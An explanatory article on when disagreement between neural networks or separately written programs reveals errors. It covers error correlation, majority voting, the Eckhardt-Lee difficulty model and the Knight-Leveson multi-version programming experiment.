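# Ensembles and error independence: when disagreement between neural networks signals a mistake

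## What does it mean for networks to disagree and for their errors to be independent?

An ensemble is a set of models, called members, that answer the same input. People mostly build ensembles for accuracy, by averaging the members' answers or taking a vote, but comparing the answers can also reveal mistakes. If a question has exactly one correct answer and two models answer it differently, an observer can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the correct answer. Disagreement can therefore warn of errors where checking answers by hand is slow or expensive. The warning fails when two models make the same mistake, because their answers match. How often that happens depends on whether the models' errors are independent or tend to occur on the same inputs.

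For neural networks, the idea goes back to *Neural Network Ensembles* (Hansen and Salamon, 1990), which showed that an ensemble of similar networks can reduce the error that remains after tuning a single network. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2017) also used ensembles to measure uncertainty. Its method is to train several networks separately (five by default) and average their predicted probabilities. The average should be less confident where the networks differ.

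### Classifiers, seeds and "independent" training

A neural network computes its output from its input through layers of simple arithmetic, using many adjustable numbers called weights. Much of the research on disagreement uses classifiers, models that sort inputs into a fixed list of classes (photographs into cats, ships, trucks and so on). *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a classifier's output as a predicted class and a confidence between 0 and 1, which is supposed to be the probability that the class is correct.

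Training starts from random weights. The training program then works through a set of examples with known answers, a small batch at a time, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the error. A single number, the random seed, typically controls the random choices in this process. *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) explains that the seed typically determines the starting weights. It may also determine which examples go into which batch and which units of the network the program temporarily switches off during training (dropout). Running the same program on the same data with a new seed produces a different network.

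*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that networks trained with the same recipe but different random seeds had an average test accuracy of 94.42%. Some exceeded 95%, which means they made over a tenth fewer errors than average, but they were no more accurate than the others on new data from the same source. Changing the seed therefore seems to affect which inputs a network gets wrong much more than how accurate it is overall. This is encouraging for catching errors by comparing networks, because the method needs networks that are equally accurate but make different mistakes.

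When a paper describes networks as "independently trained", it usually means that they have the same architecture (the arrangement of layers) and training data, and differ only in their random seed. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained every member of their ensemble on the entire training set and relied on random starting weights and random shuffling to make the members differ. They also tried bagging, a traditional alternative in which each member trains on its own random resample of the data. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and performance got worse. Training members on the same data can therefore improve performance, but it can also easily lead them to make the same mistakes.

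The phrase also has stronger senses. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) separated some of the sources of difference by training pairs of networks that differed only in their starting weights, only in the order of the data, only in the data itself, or in both data and starting weights. For different data, they split the training set into two non-overlapping halves. One can go further and change the architecture, or have different developers collect their own data and write their own code. Bethard thinks that researchers who vary only the seed, as is usual, sample "a small biased slice" of the models that one architecture can produce.

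Two models have statistically independent errors if learning that one got an input wrong doesn't change the chance that the other did too. If each is wrong on 10% of inputs, independence predicts that both are wrong on 10% of 10%, or 1%. Training models independently doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent, so someone has to measure how often the errors coincide on a set of inputs. Software engineers found the same problem with ordinary programs. Vouk and McAllister (1990), in *Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance*, a report for NASA, cite theory and experiments indicating that versions of a program written by separate developers may not fail independently.

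### What an observer can and cannot see

Suppose models A and B each answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 10 wrong. The table uses invented numbers to show one way their errors could be distributed.

| Outcome | Inputs | What an observer without the correct answers sees |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 86 | Same answer |
| Only A wrong | 4 | Different answers |
| Only B wrong | 4 | Different answers |
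| Both wrong, with different answers | 2 | Different answers |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 4 | Same answer |

The observer can see only that the two models agree on 90 inputs and disagree on 10. The disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which they give different answers, is 10%.

Both models are wrong on 6 inputs, which are called co-failures. If their errors were independent, we would expect one, so A and B share errors a good deal more often than chance would produce. On 2 of the 6, the models give different wrong answers, so comparing them still raises an alarm. On the other 4, they give the same wrong answer, and the comparison can't detect the error. These are false agreements. Vouk and McAllister point out that when a program has only two possible outputs, the row for different wrong answers disappears, since there is only one way to be wrong. Every co-failure of yes-or-no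 classifiers is therefore a false agreement. Models that choose among a thousand classes have far more ways to be wrong, so comparing them has a better chance of revealing a co-failure.

The observer's two piles could also look the same in very different cases. Both models might be right on all 90 agreed inputs and each wrong on 5 of the rest, so that comparing them exposes every error. Or they might both be right on 40 of the agreed inputs and give the same wrong answer on the other 50. Vouk and McAllister make this point about what they call back-to-back testing, in which engineers run several versions of a program on the same inputs and investigate every difference. The comparison cannot distinguish identical right answers from identical wrong ones, so they want other kinds of testing to follow it during software development.

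When networks output numbers, someone has to choose how close two answers must be to count as the same. Classifiers that output probabilities can disagree by degree. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured this by adding up how far each member's probabilities were from the ensemble's average. By this measure, two members that both answer "cat", one at 95% and the other at 40%, disagree even though their answers match.

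### What a useful alarm has to do

An alarm should sound when there is an error and seldom sound otherwise. Either requirement is trivial to meet alone, since an alarm can catch every error by sounding on every input, or avoid false alarms by never sounding.

If model A in the table is the one in use and B only checks it, B exposes 6 of A's 10 errors by disagreeing, so its coverage (the share of one model's errors that another exposes) is 60%. The models disagree 10 times in all, and in the other 4 cases A is right and B is wrong. A disagreement always means that at least one model is wrong, since two different answers cannot both be right, but as a warning about A it is a false alarm 4 times in 10. The comparison alone doesn't show which model is wrong. For this reason, back-to-back testers search every version of a program for faults after a difference, even when only one version disagrees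 with the rest.

If the alarm is a graded score, someone must also choose the threshold at which it sounds. A lower threshold catches more errors but produces more false alarms. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) avoid this choice in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* by measuring the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For error detection, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. B's alarm about A has an AUROC of about 0.78, if ties count as half.

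The natural comparison for that figure is how well the confidence that A already outputs predicts its errors. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested this kind of prediction on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that was wrong on about 5% of them. Treating low confidence as the sign of error gave an AUROC of 0.93. A second network is therefore worth running only if it adds information about A's errors that A's confidence doesn't already provide.

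Confidence can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated, meaning that it doesn't match how often the answers are correct. In the same experiment, the network's average confidence on its wrong answers was 80%. Guo and colleagues illustrate calibration with 100 predictions, each made with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. They found that the networks of their day were typically overconfident, but *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families are both accurate and well calibrated. Even well-calibrated confidence can fail to show which answers are wrong. A classifier that reports 90% confidence on every input and is right on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

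### Unfamiliar and hostile inputs

Everything so far assumes that the inputs resemble the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a source that differs from the training data. Google PAIR's *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles* (2023) gives the example of a handwritten-digit classifier that is shown a picture of a shoe. The classifier must still choose a digit, and it may choose "2" with very high confidence. According to Google PAIR, an ensemble might do better because training places few constraints on a network's outputs far from the training data, so networks with different starting weights tend to give different confident answers there.

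The hope has limits. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed letters to an ensemble that had trained only on digits, and its members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. Unfamiliar inputs can resemble something familiar, and they will resemble it for every member at once. (Hendrycks and Gimpel also treat detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting wrong answers as separate problems. A model can answer an unfamiliar input correctly, and it can get a perfectly ordinary one wrong.)

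An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. The alteration can be so small that the original and altered pictures seem identical to the human eye (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*). *Adversarial Examples* (2018) recounts the best-known case, in which a classifier labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence and, after a slight change to the picture, labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

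A change designed to make one network err often makes a second network err too, so comparing their outputs may not reveal the mistake. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, report that in many cases the same altered input causes errors in models with different architectures and different training subsets. This effect, called transfer, is a reason not to rely on networks to make independent errors, even when they are "independently trained" in the stronger senses.

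### Three uses of disagreement

People ask three different things of disagreement, and the table of 100 inputs gives a different verdict on each.

One use of disagreement is to estimate how often a model is wrong without having correct answers to check against. In the table, the disagreement rate and A's error rate are both 10%, but only because two counts happen to be equal. The models agreed on 4 of the inputs A got wrong, and they disagreed on 4 inputs where only B was wrong. As Jiang and colleagues note, two models with the same error rate can have a disagreement rate anywhere from zero, if they make identical errors, to twice the error rate, if their errors never overlap.

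Another use of disagreement is to identify which answers are wrong, but the cancellation doesn't help with that. Someone who rechecks A's answer on all 10 disputed inputs will correct 6 errors, find that 4 answers were already right, and leave 4 other errors uncorrected.

The most demanding use of agreement is to guarantee that an answer is right. In the table, 86 of the 90 agreed answers are correct, or about 96%, compared with 90% for A alone, so agreement makes an answer more credible. But a guarantee would require that the networks never agree on a wrong answer, or at least do so less often than some known limit, and no one can work out that limit from the agreements alone.

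## How many errors can disagreement reveal?

Two models' error rates limit how many errors they can share, but usually leave a wide range. When every question has two possible answers, the error rates, p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between the models' errors, ρ, together determine how often the models disagree, how many errors the disagreements reveal and how many stay hidden.

### Two models, two answers

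For every input, write down 1 for a model if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The average of these error indicators is the model's error rate p, and their standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Now multiply the two models' indicators together. The product is 1 only where both models are wrong, so its average is the co-failure rate, and with two possible answers every co-failure is a false agreement. Subtracting p₁p₂ from that average gives the covariance of the errors, and dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives ρ. Rearranging:

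false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this identity for language models that judge whether claims are true. The paper applies it only to false claims, where an error always means accepting the claim, but the algebra is the same for any two-answer question.

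The other quantities follow by subtraction. The first model is wrong alone on p₁ minus the false agreements, and the second is wrong alone on p₂ minus the false agreements. Adding these gives

disagreement rate = p₁ + p₂ − 2 × false agreement

The coverage of the first model's errors is 1 − (false agreement ÷ p₁). Suppose that two models are each wrong on 10% of inputs:

| ρ | False agreement | Disagreement rate | Coverage | Error rate among agreed answers |
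|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.11 (the minimum) | 0% | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 90% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 45% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

When ρ rises from 0 to 0.5, an agreed answer becomes about five times as likely to be wrong. The models nevertheless look better to an observer, because they agree on 91% of inputs rather than 82%.

When the two error rates are equal, coverage simplifies to (1 − p)(1 − ρ). Greater accuracy therefore does little for coverage if the correlation stays the same. If two models are each wrong on only 1% of inputs and ρ = 0.5, disagreement still reveals just under half of each model's errors. These models make far fewer errors than less accurate ones, but their shared errors are about 50 times as common as they would be if the errors were independent.

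Gorbett and colleagues warn that the correlation term is often small compared with the independence term, so reducing ρ may achieve little. Whether this is true depends on the error rates, and correlation matters most when the models are accurate. For two models with the same error rate p, the correlation term is larger whenever ρ exceeds p/(1 − p), which is 0.11 for models that are wrong 10% of the time and 0.43 for models that are wrong 30% of the time.

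Their other warning, that a checker with less correlated errors may also make more errors, seems to merit more attention. If we replace the checker for the first model above, which had ρ = 0.5, with one that is wrong on 20% of inputs but has ρ = 0.3, false agreement goes from 5.5% to 5.6%, so the new checker is no better at exposing errors. It also disagrees with the first model on 18.8% of inputs, about twice as many as before, and more than three quarters of these disagreements are the checker's own mistakes.

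### The limits that error rates impose

Without knowing ρ, one can still say how large or small the overlap could be. Two models cannot share more errors than the more accurate one makes. And if their error rates add up to more than 100%, some of the errors have to overlap. These limits are the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ false agreement ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

For any pair of reasonably accurate models, the lower bound on shared errors is zero, which is uninformative. The upper bound can be far above the overlap expected from independent errors. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of two models that are wrong 10% and 5% of the time. They would both be wrong on 0.5% of inputs if their errors were independent, but could both be wrong on as much as 5%. In the second case, the models would still disagree on 5% of inputs, but only because the weaker model makes extra mistakes, so the disagreement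 would reveal none of the better model's errors.

The correlation ρ is easy to misread on its own. In the second case of that example, it is only about 0.69 even though the errors overlap as much as they can, because errors that occur at different rates cannot be perfectly correlated. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also report ρ as a fraction of the largest value that the two error rates permit.

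### What the observer can work out

Someone without the correct answers can't use most of this arithmetic, since p₁, p₂ and ρ are all unknown. What they do have is the disagreement rate, which, as *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) points out, anyone can estimate from inputs without labels. Rearranging the second formula shows what it is worth:

average error rate = ½ × disagreement rate + false agreement

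*Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms* (2021) uses the general version of this identity, in which both terms on the right are averages over pairs of members. Since false agreement can't be negative, the average error rate is at least half the disagreement rate. Models that disagree on 9% of inputs therefore have an average error rate of at least 4.5%. There is no useful upper limit, because the models could be wrong on every input they agree on.

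A disagreement rate of 9% fits the pair with 10% error rates and ρ = 0.5 and, equally well, a pair with independent errors that are each wrong about 4.7% of the time. When the models agree, they are wrong 6% of the time in the first case and about 0.25% of the time in the second.

A disagreement also doesn't show which model is wrong. With two possible answers and equally accurate models, each is wrong in half of their disagreements, whatever the value of ρ. Knowing the error rates helps a little. If the models are wrong 10% and 5% of the time, with independent errors, the weaker one is wrong in 68% of disagreements. Choosing the better model's answer therefore improves the odds, but that answer is still wrong in about a third of disagreements, and the error rates must first be measured on labelled data.

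### More than two answers

With more possible answers, the first formula gives the co-failure rate, and only some co-failures are false agreements. The rest count as disagreements, so

disagreement rate = p₁ + p₂ − co-failure rate − false agreement

Both networks in the earlier pair with ρ = 0.5 are wrong on 5.5% of inputs. If their wrong answers match half the time, false agreement falls to 2.75% and coverage rises from 45% to 72.5%. If there are ten classes and each wrong answer is a random pick from the nine wrong ones, the answers match one time in nine, and coverage is about 94%.

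Mistakes are unlikely to be that scattered in practice, since a blurry cat looks more like a dog than like a ship. How often the wrong answers match can't be determined from ρ. However, in the case where half the wrong answers match, both models are wrong in almost a quarter of the disagreements, so even a perfect method of choosing between them would fail there.

### From two models to many

Adding a third model makes a majority vote possible, which can suggest which model is wrong. The classic argument for voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for a choice between two answers, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that the voters are right or wrong independently of each other. Under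 these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right as the (odd) number of voters grows, and the probability approaches 1.

The error rate of a majority vote falls quickly as members are added. If each member is independently wrong 10% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time, a majority of five 0.9% and a majority of nine 0.09%. This happens for the same reason that the share of heads in many tosses of a biased coin settles close to the coin's true bias.

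The argument depends on the premise that voters err independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why voters can violate this premise even if they never influence each other. A secret ballot prevents jurors from swaying one another, but jurors who heard the same misleading witness will still tend to err together. Networks trained separately on the same data are in much the same position.

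Looking at one kind of input at a time may restore independence by fixing whatever the members have in common, but the other premise then tends to fail, because each member is more likely to be wrong than right on some kinds of input. Suppose each member has a 60% chance of error on a difficult tenth of the inputs and a 4.4% chance on the rest, independently of the other members. Each is then wrong on about 10% of inputs overall. As the ensemble grows, its majority becomes almost certainly right on the easy inputs and almost certainly wrong on the difficult ones. Voting therefore adds about as many errors as it removes, and the majority also ends up wrong on about 10% of inputs.

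Adding members also makes a few dissenting votes weaker evidence that the majority is wrong. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) considers the theorem from the position of a user who sees only the votes. With twenty independent members that are each right 90% of the time, about 61% of questions get at least two votes on each side, although the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time. Flagging every such split as a mistake would therefore produce almost nothing but false alarms.

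The margin of the vote is more informative. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that fourteen independent members with 70% accuracy have a correct majority 93.8% of the time, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. Two such members that agree are also right 84.5% of the time, because opposing votes cancel when errors are independent and only the margin matters. If all k members agree, their answer is right with probability 1/(1 + (error rate ÷ accuracy)ᵏ). For members that are wrong 10% of the time, this is 98.8% with two members and 99.86% with three. These figures are reliable only if the members' errors are independent.

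### The effective number of votes

A common way to account for correlation is to ask how many independent members would be worth as much as the correlated ones. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives the underlying formula. If k members' errors each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k). The average of n independent errors has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

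effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, three members are worth 1.5 independent votes and nine are worth 1.8. The total approaches 1/ρ as the ensemble grows, so here it never reaches 2. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) credits the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish and finds that a panel of nine language models was worth about two votes.

The formula assumes that every pair has roughly the same correlation. Kohli checks this by dividing k by the largest eigenvalue of the table of pairwise correlations, which doesn't require the assumption, and gets nearly the same result.

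The effective number describes the variance of an average, and a majority vote can behave quite differently. In the example with the difficult tenth of inputs, ρ is about 0.31, so the formula gives a very large ensemble an effective number of 3.2 votes, even though its majority vote is no more accurate than a single member.

### Why pairs of models are not enough

The all-wrong rate β, the share of inputs on which every member is wrong, is the number that matters for catching errors with a large ensemble. On questions with two possible answers, these are exactly the errors that produce no disagreement. Chen also shows that a system that outputs one of its members' answers cannot have an accuracy above 1 − β, whether it takes a vote or sends each question to the model that seems best suited to it, because every member is wrong on the remaining inputs.

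One might hope to calculate β from the correlations between pairs, which are what researchers usually report. Chen gives a counterexample with three models, each wrong half the time, in which every pair has independent errors. The inputs fall into four equally common groups, and there are two ways to arrange the errors:

| Group of inputs | Who is wrong, first arrangement | Who is wrong, second arrangement |
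|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A only |
| 3 | A and C | B only |
| 4 | B and C | C only |

In both arrangements each model is wrong on two groups out of four, and each pair is wrong together on exactly one, as independence requires. But all three are never wrong together in the first arrangement, and they are wrong together 25% of the time in the second. (If the three were fully independent, and not just independent in pairs, the figure would be 12.5%.)

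On two-answer questions, both arrangements produce a unanimous vote on a quarter of the inputs and a two-to-one split on the rest, so an observer couldn't tell them apart by counting votes. In the first arrangement, a unanimous answer is always right and the majority in a split is always wrong, while in the second both are reversed.

The same thing happens with models that are wrong less than half the time. Suppose three models are each wrong on 10% of inputs, and the errors of every pair have ρ = 0.5, so any two models are both wrong on 5.5%. If these shared errors all fall on the same inputs, all three models are wrong on 5.5% of inputs and disagree on another 13.5%. The odd one out is then always wrong, and a majority vote has an error rate of 5.5%. But all three models could instead be wrong together on just 1% of inputs, with each pair wrong on another 4.5% where the third model is right.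 They would still disagree on 13.5% of inputs, but the odd one out would always be right, and the majority would be wrong on 14.5%, which is worse than a single model.

So the arrangement in which a disagreement alarm misses the fewest errors is also the one in which a majority vote does the most damage. That damage is limited, though. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* notes that the majority's error rate is at most twice the average member's, because at least half the members must be wrong whenever the majority is.

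The uncertainty about β grows with the size of the ensemble. Suppose there are nine models, again with 10% error rates and ρ = 0.5 for every pair. Chen describes a "common-shock" structure in which all models fail together on certain inputs and err independently on the others. When this structure is fitted to these numbers, all nine models fail together on 5.3% of inputs, and adding more models can't reduce that. If each input instead has its own probability of causing a model to err, and these probabilities follow a beta distribution with the same error rate and ρ, all nine are wrong on only about 1.4%. Both ensembles have 1.8 effective votes. Pairwise data still give an upper bound, since β can't exceed the co-failure rate of any pair, but finding its actual value requires grading all the models on the same questions.

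### Why disagreement helps an average

Disagreement has a much firmer link to accuracy when an ensemble averages its members' outputs and pays a squared penalty for error. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed that for networks with numerical outputs

ensemble loss = average member loss − variance of the members' predictions

The last term, the ambiguity, is the average squared distance between a member's prediction and the ensemble's. It can't be negative, so the ensemble is never worse than its average member. If two members disagree more but each has the same loss as before, the average of their predictions must have a lower loss.

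The same holds for classifiers under the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others). *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) describes the variance as the improvement one can expect from ensembling. Equation 6 in the paper reverses the sign by setting ensemble loss minus average member loss equal to the variance, which would make the variance negative. The inequality just before it and the derivation in the appendix have the right sign.

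The variance still does not detect errors, because, as *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) points out, it is the same whatever the correct answer is. Suppose one member gives "cat" a probability of 90% and "dog" 10%, while another gives each 50%. The ensemble gives "cat" 70%, and the variance is 0.08. If the picture shows a cat, the members' average loss is 0.26 and the ensemble's is 0.18. If it shows a dog, the losses are 1.06 and 0.98. Averaging reduces the loss by 0.08 in both cases, although the ensemble is right in the first and wrong in the second.

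The members' average loss is at least as large as the variance, because the ensemble's loss can't be below zero. A large variance therefore guarantees a large average loss. But Krogh and Vedelsby point out that the error can also be large when the variance is low. For example, two members that both give "cat" 90% for a picture of a dog have a variance of zero and a loss of 1.62 each.

Disagreement may still track error fairly well in a particular case. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five small networks to approximate a square wave, a function that jumps between two values, and saw a strong but imperfect match between ambiguity and error. They then used ambiguity to choose training examples. Starting from a single example, they repeatedly took 800 random inputs, picked the one on which the networks disagreed most, added it to the training set with its correct value and trained again. The resulting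 ensembles were significantly more accurate than ones trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples.

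## Why do systems built separately fail on the same inputs?

The correlation ρ measures how much two models' errors overlap, but it doesn't explain the overlap. An explanation came from software engineers, who compared separately written programs before anyone compared neural networks this way. In N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in the late 1970s, separate teams write several versions of a program from one specification. A computer runs every version on each input and uses the majority output. Other designs use two versions and treat any difference as an alarm. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention railway software in the Gothenburg area that turned the signals red when two programs gave different results. Many engineers assumed that separate teams would make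 mistakes independently.

### The difficulty function

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows why separately built versions usually don't fail independently, even if the teams never communicate. Let θ(x) be the probability that a version produced by a given process gets input x wrong. This is the difficulty function, which Eckhardt and Lee call the intensity of coincident errors. The process might be "give this specification to a new team" or, for neural networks, "run this training program with a new random seed". The model assumes that each version is an independent draw from the process, which is a very good fit for networks that differ only in their seeds.

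The average version's failure rate is E[θ], the mean of θ over all inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs. On any one input, two independently drawn versions both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging this over the inputs gives

co-failure rate = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where Var(θ) is the variance of the difficulty from input to input. Independence predicts only the first term. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs is equally difficult. So if some inputs are harder than others, versions from the same process will, on average, fail together more often than independence predicts.

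Suppose that 90% of inputs are easy, with a 1% chance of failure, and the other 10% are hard, with a 50% chance. Each version then fails on 5.9% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 0.35% of inputs, but the true figure is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5², or about 2.5%, roughly seven times as high. The figure is higher because one version's failure is evidence that the input is hard. About 85% of failures occur on hard inputs, so once one version has failed, the other's chance of failing rises from 5.9% to 42.5%.

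Programs that rarely fail can still fail together if their failures are concentrated on a few inputs. Eckhardt and Lee imagine a population of programs that all succeed on about 99% of inputs. On each remaining input, between 1% and 10% of the programs fail. The average program fails on only two in 10,000 inputs. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five such programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs, but under the model, reaching that rate takes seventeen programs.

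The result is about averages over many draws, so a particular pair of versions can still fail on entirely separate inputs. The model is also hard to apply to real programs. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls it essentially conceptual because its quantities are difficult to estimate. Measuring θ for an input requires many versions, and few projects can pay for more than two or three. This is less of an obstacle with neural networks, since anyone with enough computing power can rerun the training program.

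Inputs can also be hard for reasons unrelated to what people find difficult. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes an effect called error masking. Suppose a program outputs 1 if at least one of several conditions is true. A mistake about one condition then affects the output only if all the others are false, since otherwise the output is 1 anyway. The same inputs therefore hide or expose mistakes in every version of the program. If the correct output is 0 on a tenth of inputs, versions whose internal mistakes are independent will still fail together about ten times as often as their individual failure rates suggest.

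### Different methods can have different hard inputs

Versions from one process share a difficulty function, but versions from different processes need not. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by different methods. If the methods A and B have difficulty functions θ_A and θ_B, then

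co-failure rate = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. This happens when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose, in the earlier example, that a tenth of inputs are hard for method B, but none of these are hard for method A. Each version still fails on 5.9% of inputs, but they fail together on only 0.11%, compared with 0.35% under independence and 2.5% when the hard inputs are the same. If the two hard tenths overlap as much as expected by chance, so that 1% of inputs are hard for both methods, the versions fail together exactly as often as they would under independence. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, shows that the same is possible for redundant hardware, where the chance of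 failure varies with operating conditions.

Bishop gives a real case of negatively correlated failures. In the Project on Diverse Software, teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote programs for a nuclear reactor's protection system. Some faults in two of the programs affected similar functions but never caused failures on the same input. One program's fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other's could only produce a wrong 0, so whenever one function was wrong, the other was right.

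Other pairs of faults in the same project had strong positive correlations, mostly because of problems in the teams' shared requirements. Separate development can't protect against an error in a shared specification, and ordinary testing may not find it either. In a German experiment that Bishop reviews, specification faults were 12 of all 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing.

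*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) distinguishes between leaving diversity to chance and forcing it, for example by requiring teams to use different programming languages. Forcing diversity does not guarantee that the systems will fail independently, because the same inputs may be hard in every language.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption. Students in advanced computer science classes wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to read simulated radar reflections, check 15 mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. One condition was that a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. Each program produced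 241 yes-or-no results per input. Knight and Leveson recorded a failure if the program crashed or any result differed from that of a reference program, which earlier researchers had run on several million test cases.

The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another, but they could consult any books. Each program had to pass 200 random acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson generated a different set for each program so that the screening wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on the same one million random inputs.

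Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the worst failed on about 1%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 127 such inputs. The excess was about 100 standard deviations (z = 100.51), and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

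The tenfold excess understates the dependence because each input counts once, no matter how many programs fail on it. More than half of the 1,255 inputs caused at least three programs to fail, and two inputs caused eight to fail. Counting every pair of programs that failed on the same input gives 4,550 cases, about 36 times as many as independence predicts.

In their preliminary analysis, Knight and Leveson found that every fault shared by several programs involved programs from both universities, so a shared university doesn't explain these faults.

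One fault involved comparing angles. The specification required programs to compare angles using a function that ignored very small differences, but four programmers compared the cosines of the angles instead. With exact arithmetic this would give the same answer, but with limited precision it can fail in borderline cases. The fault caused between 71 and 206 failures per program.

The other fault concerned three points on a straight line. A program can check for this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0° if the other two lie in the same direction and 180° if they lie on opposite sides. More than one programmer forgot the 180° case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed on all 37 inputs where the second did.

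Programs that share a fault may still rarely fail together. The cosine fault made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times in a million. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) explains that many of the joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. This fits the difficulty function, under which versions can contain different mistakes and still be likely to fail on the same inputs. The students' reports also fit, since they gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the task had been hardest.

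### The objections

Avizienis and three of his former students at UCLA objected that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise, not N-version programming as it should be done. They said the students who wrote the programs had followed no proper development standards, 200 acceptance tests were too few, and the task was too small to allow much diversity. They also pointed to their own study of flight control software, which had found only one identical pair among 82 faults detected before acceptance.

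Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, much less often than the programs in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. Their acceptance tests only screened programs that the students had already tested themselves. The UCLA flight control programs were also small by industrial standards. Their specification was 64 pages long, compared with six for Knight and Leveson's, partly because it dictated the algorithms, which left less room for diversity. Testing independence also requires counting joint failures rather than identical faults, and the UCLA group had not reported joint failures.

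The critics were probably right that careful development reduces the number of shared faults. Bishop reports that one later project, with a stricter process and much more testing, ended with 11 fault-free programs out of 12. But better procedures didn't always make failures independent. When NASA and four universities produced 20 programs by a method closely related to UCLA's, the researchers again rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, and the average group of three failed only about four times less often than a single program.

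Another objection, from the critic Mark Joseph, matters more for using disagreement as an alarm. He argued that a multi-version system gives a wrong result only if the versions make similar errors, whereas Knight and Leveson counted any joint failure, even if the versions' errors differed. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has failed if it can't deliver a correct result, which is reasonable for a missile interceptor but not for a system that can stop safely and call for help. They also reported that voting separately on each of the 241 results gave the same findings. Since each result is a yes or a no, this suggests that programs that failed together usually had at least one wrong result in common. Comparing all 241 results could still have exposed some of these failures.

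Bishop also questions how typical the task was. Its specification combines many conditions with "or", so error masking could have increased joint failures by a factor of ten or more. He suggests the task may be close to a worst case. Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to this one application.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

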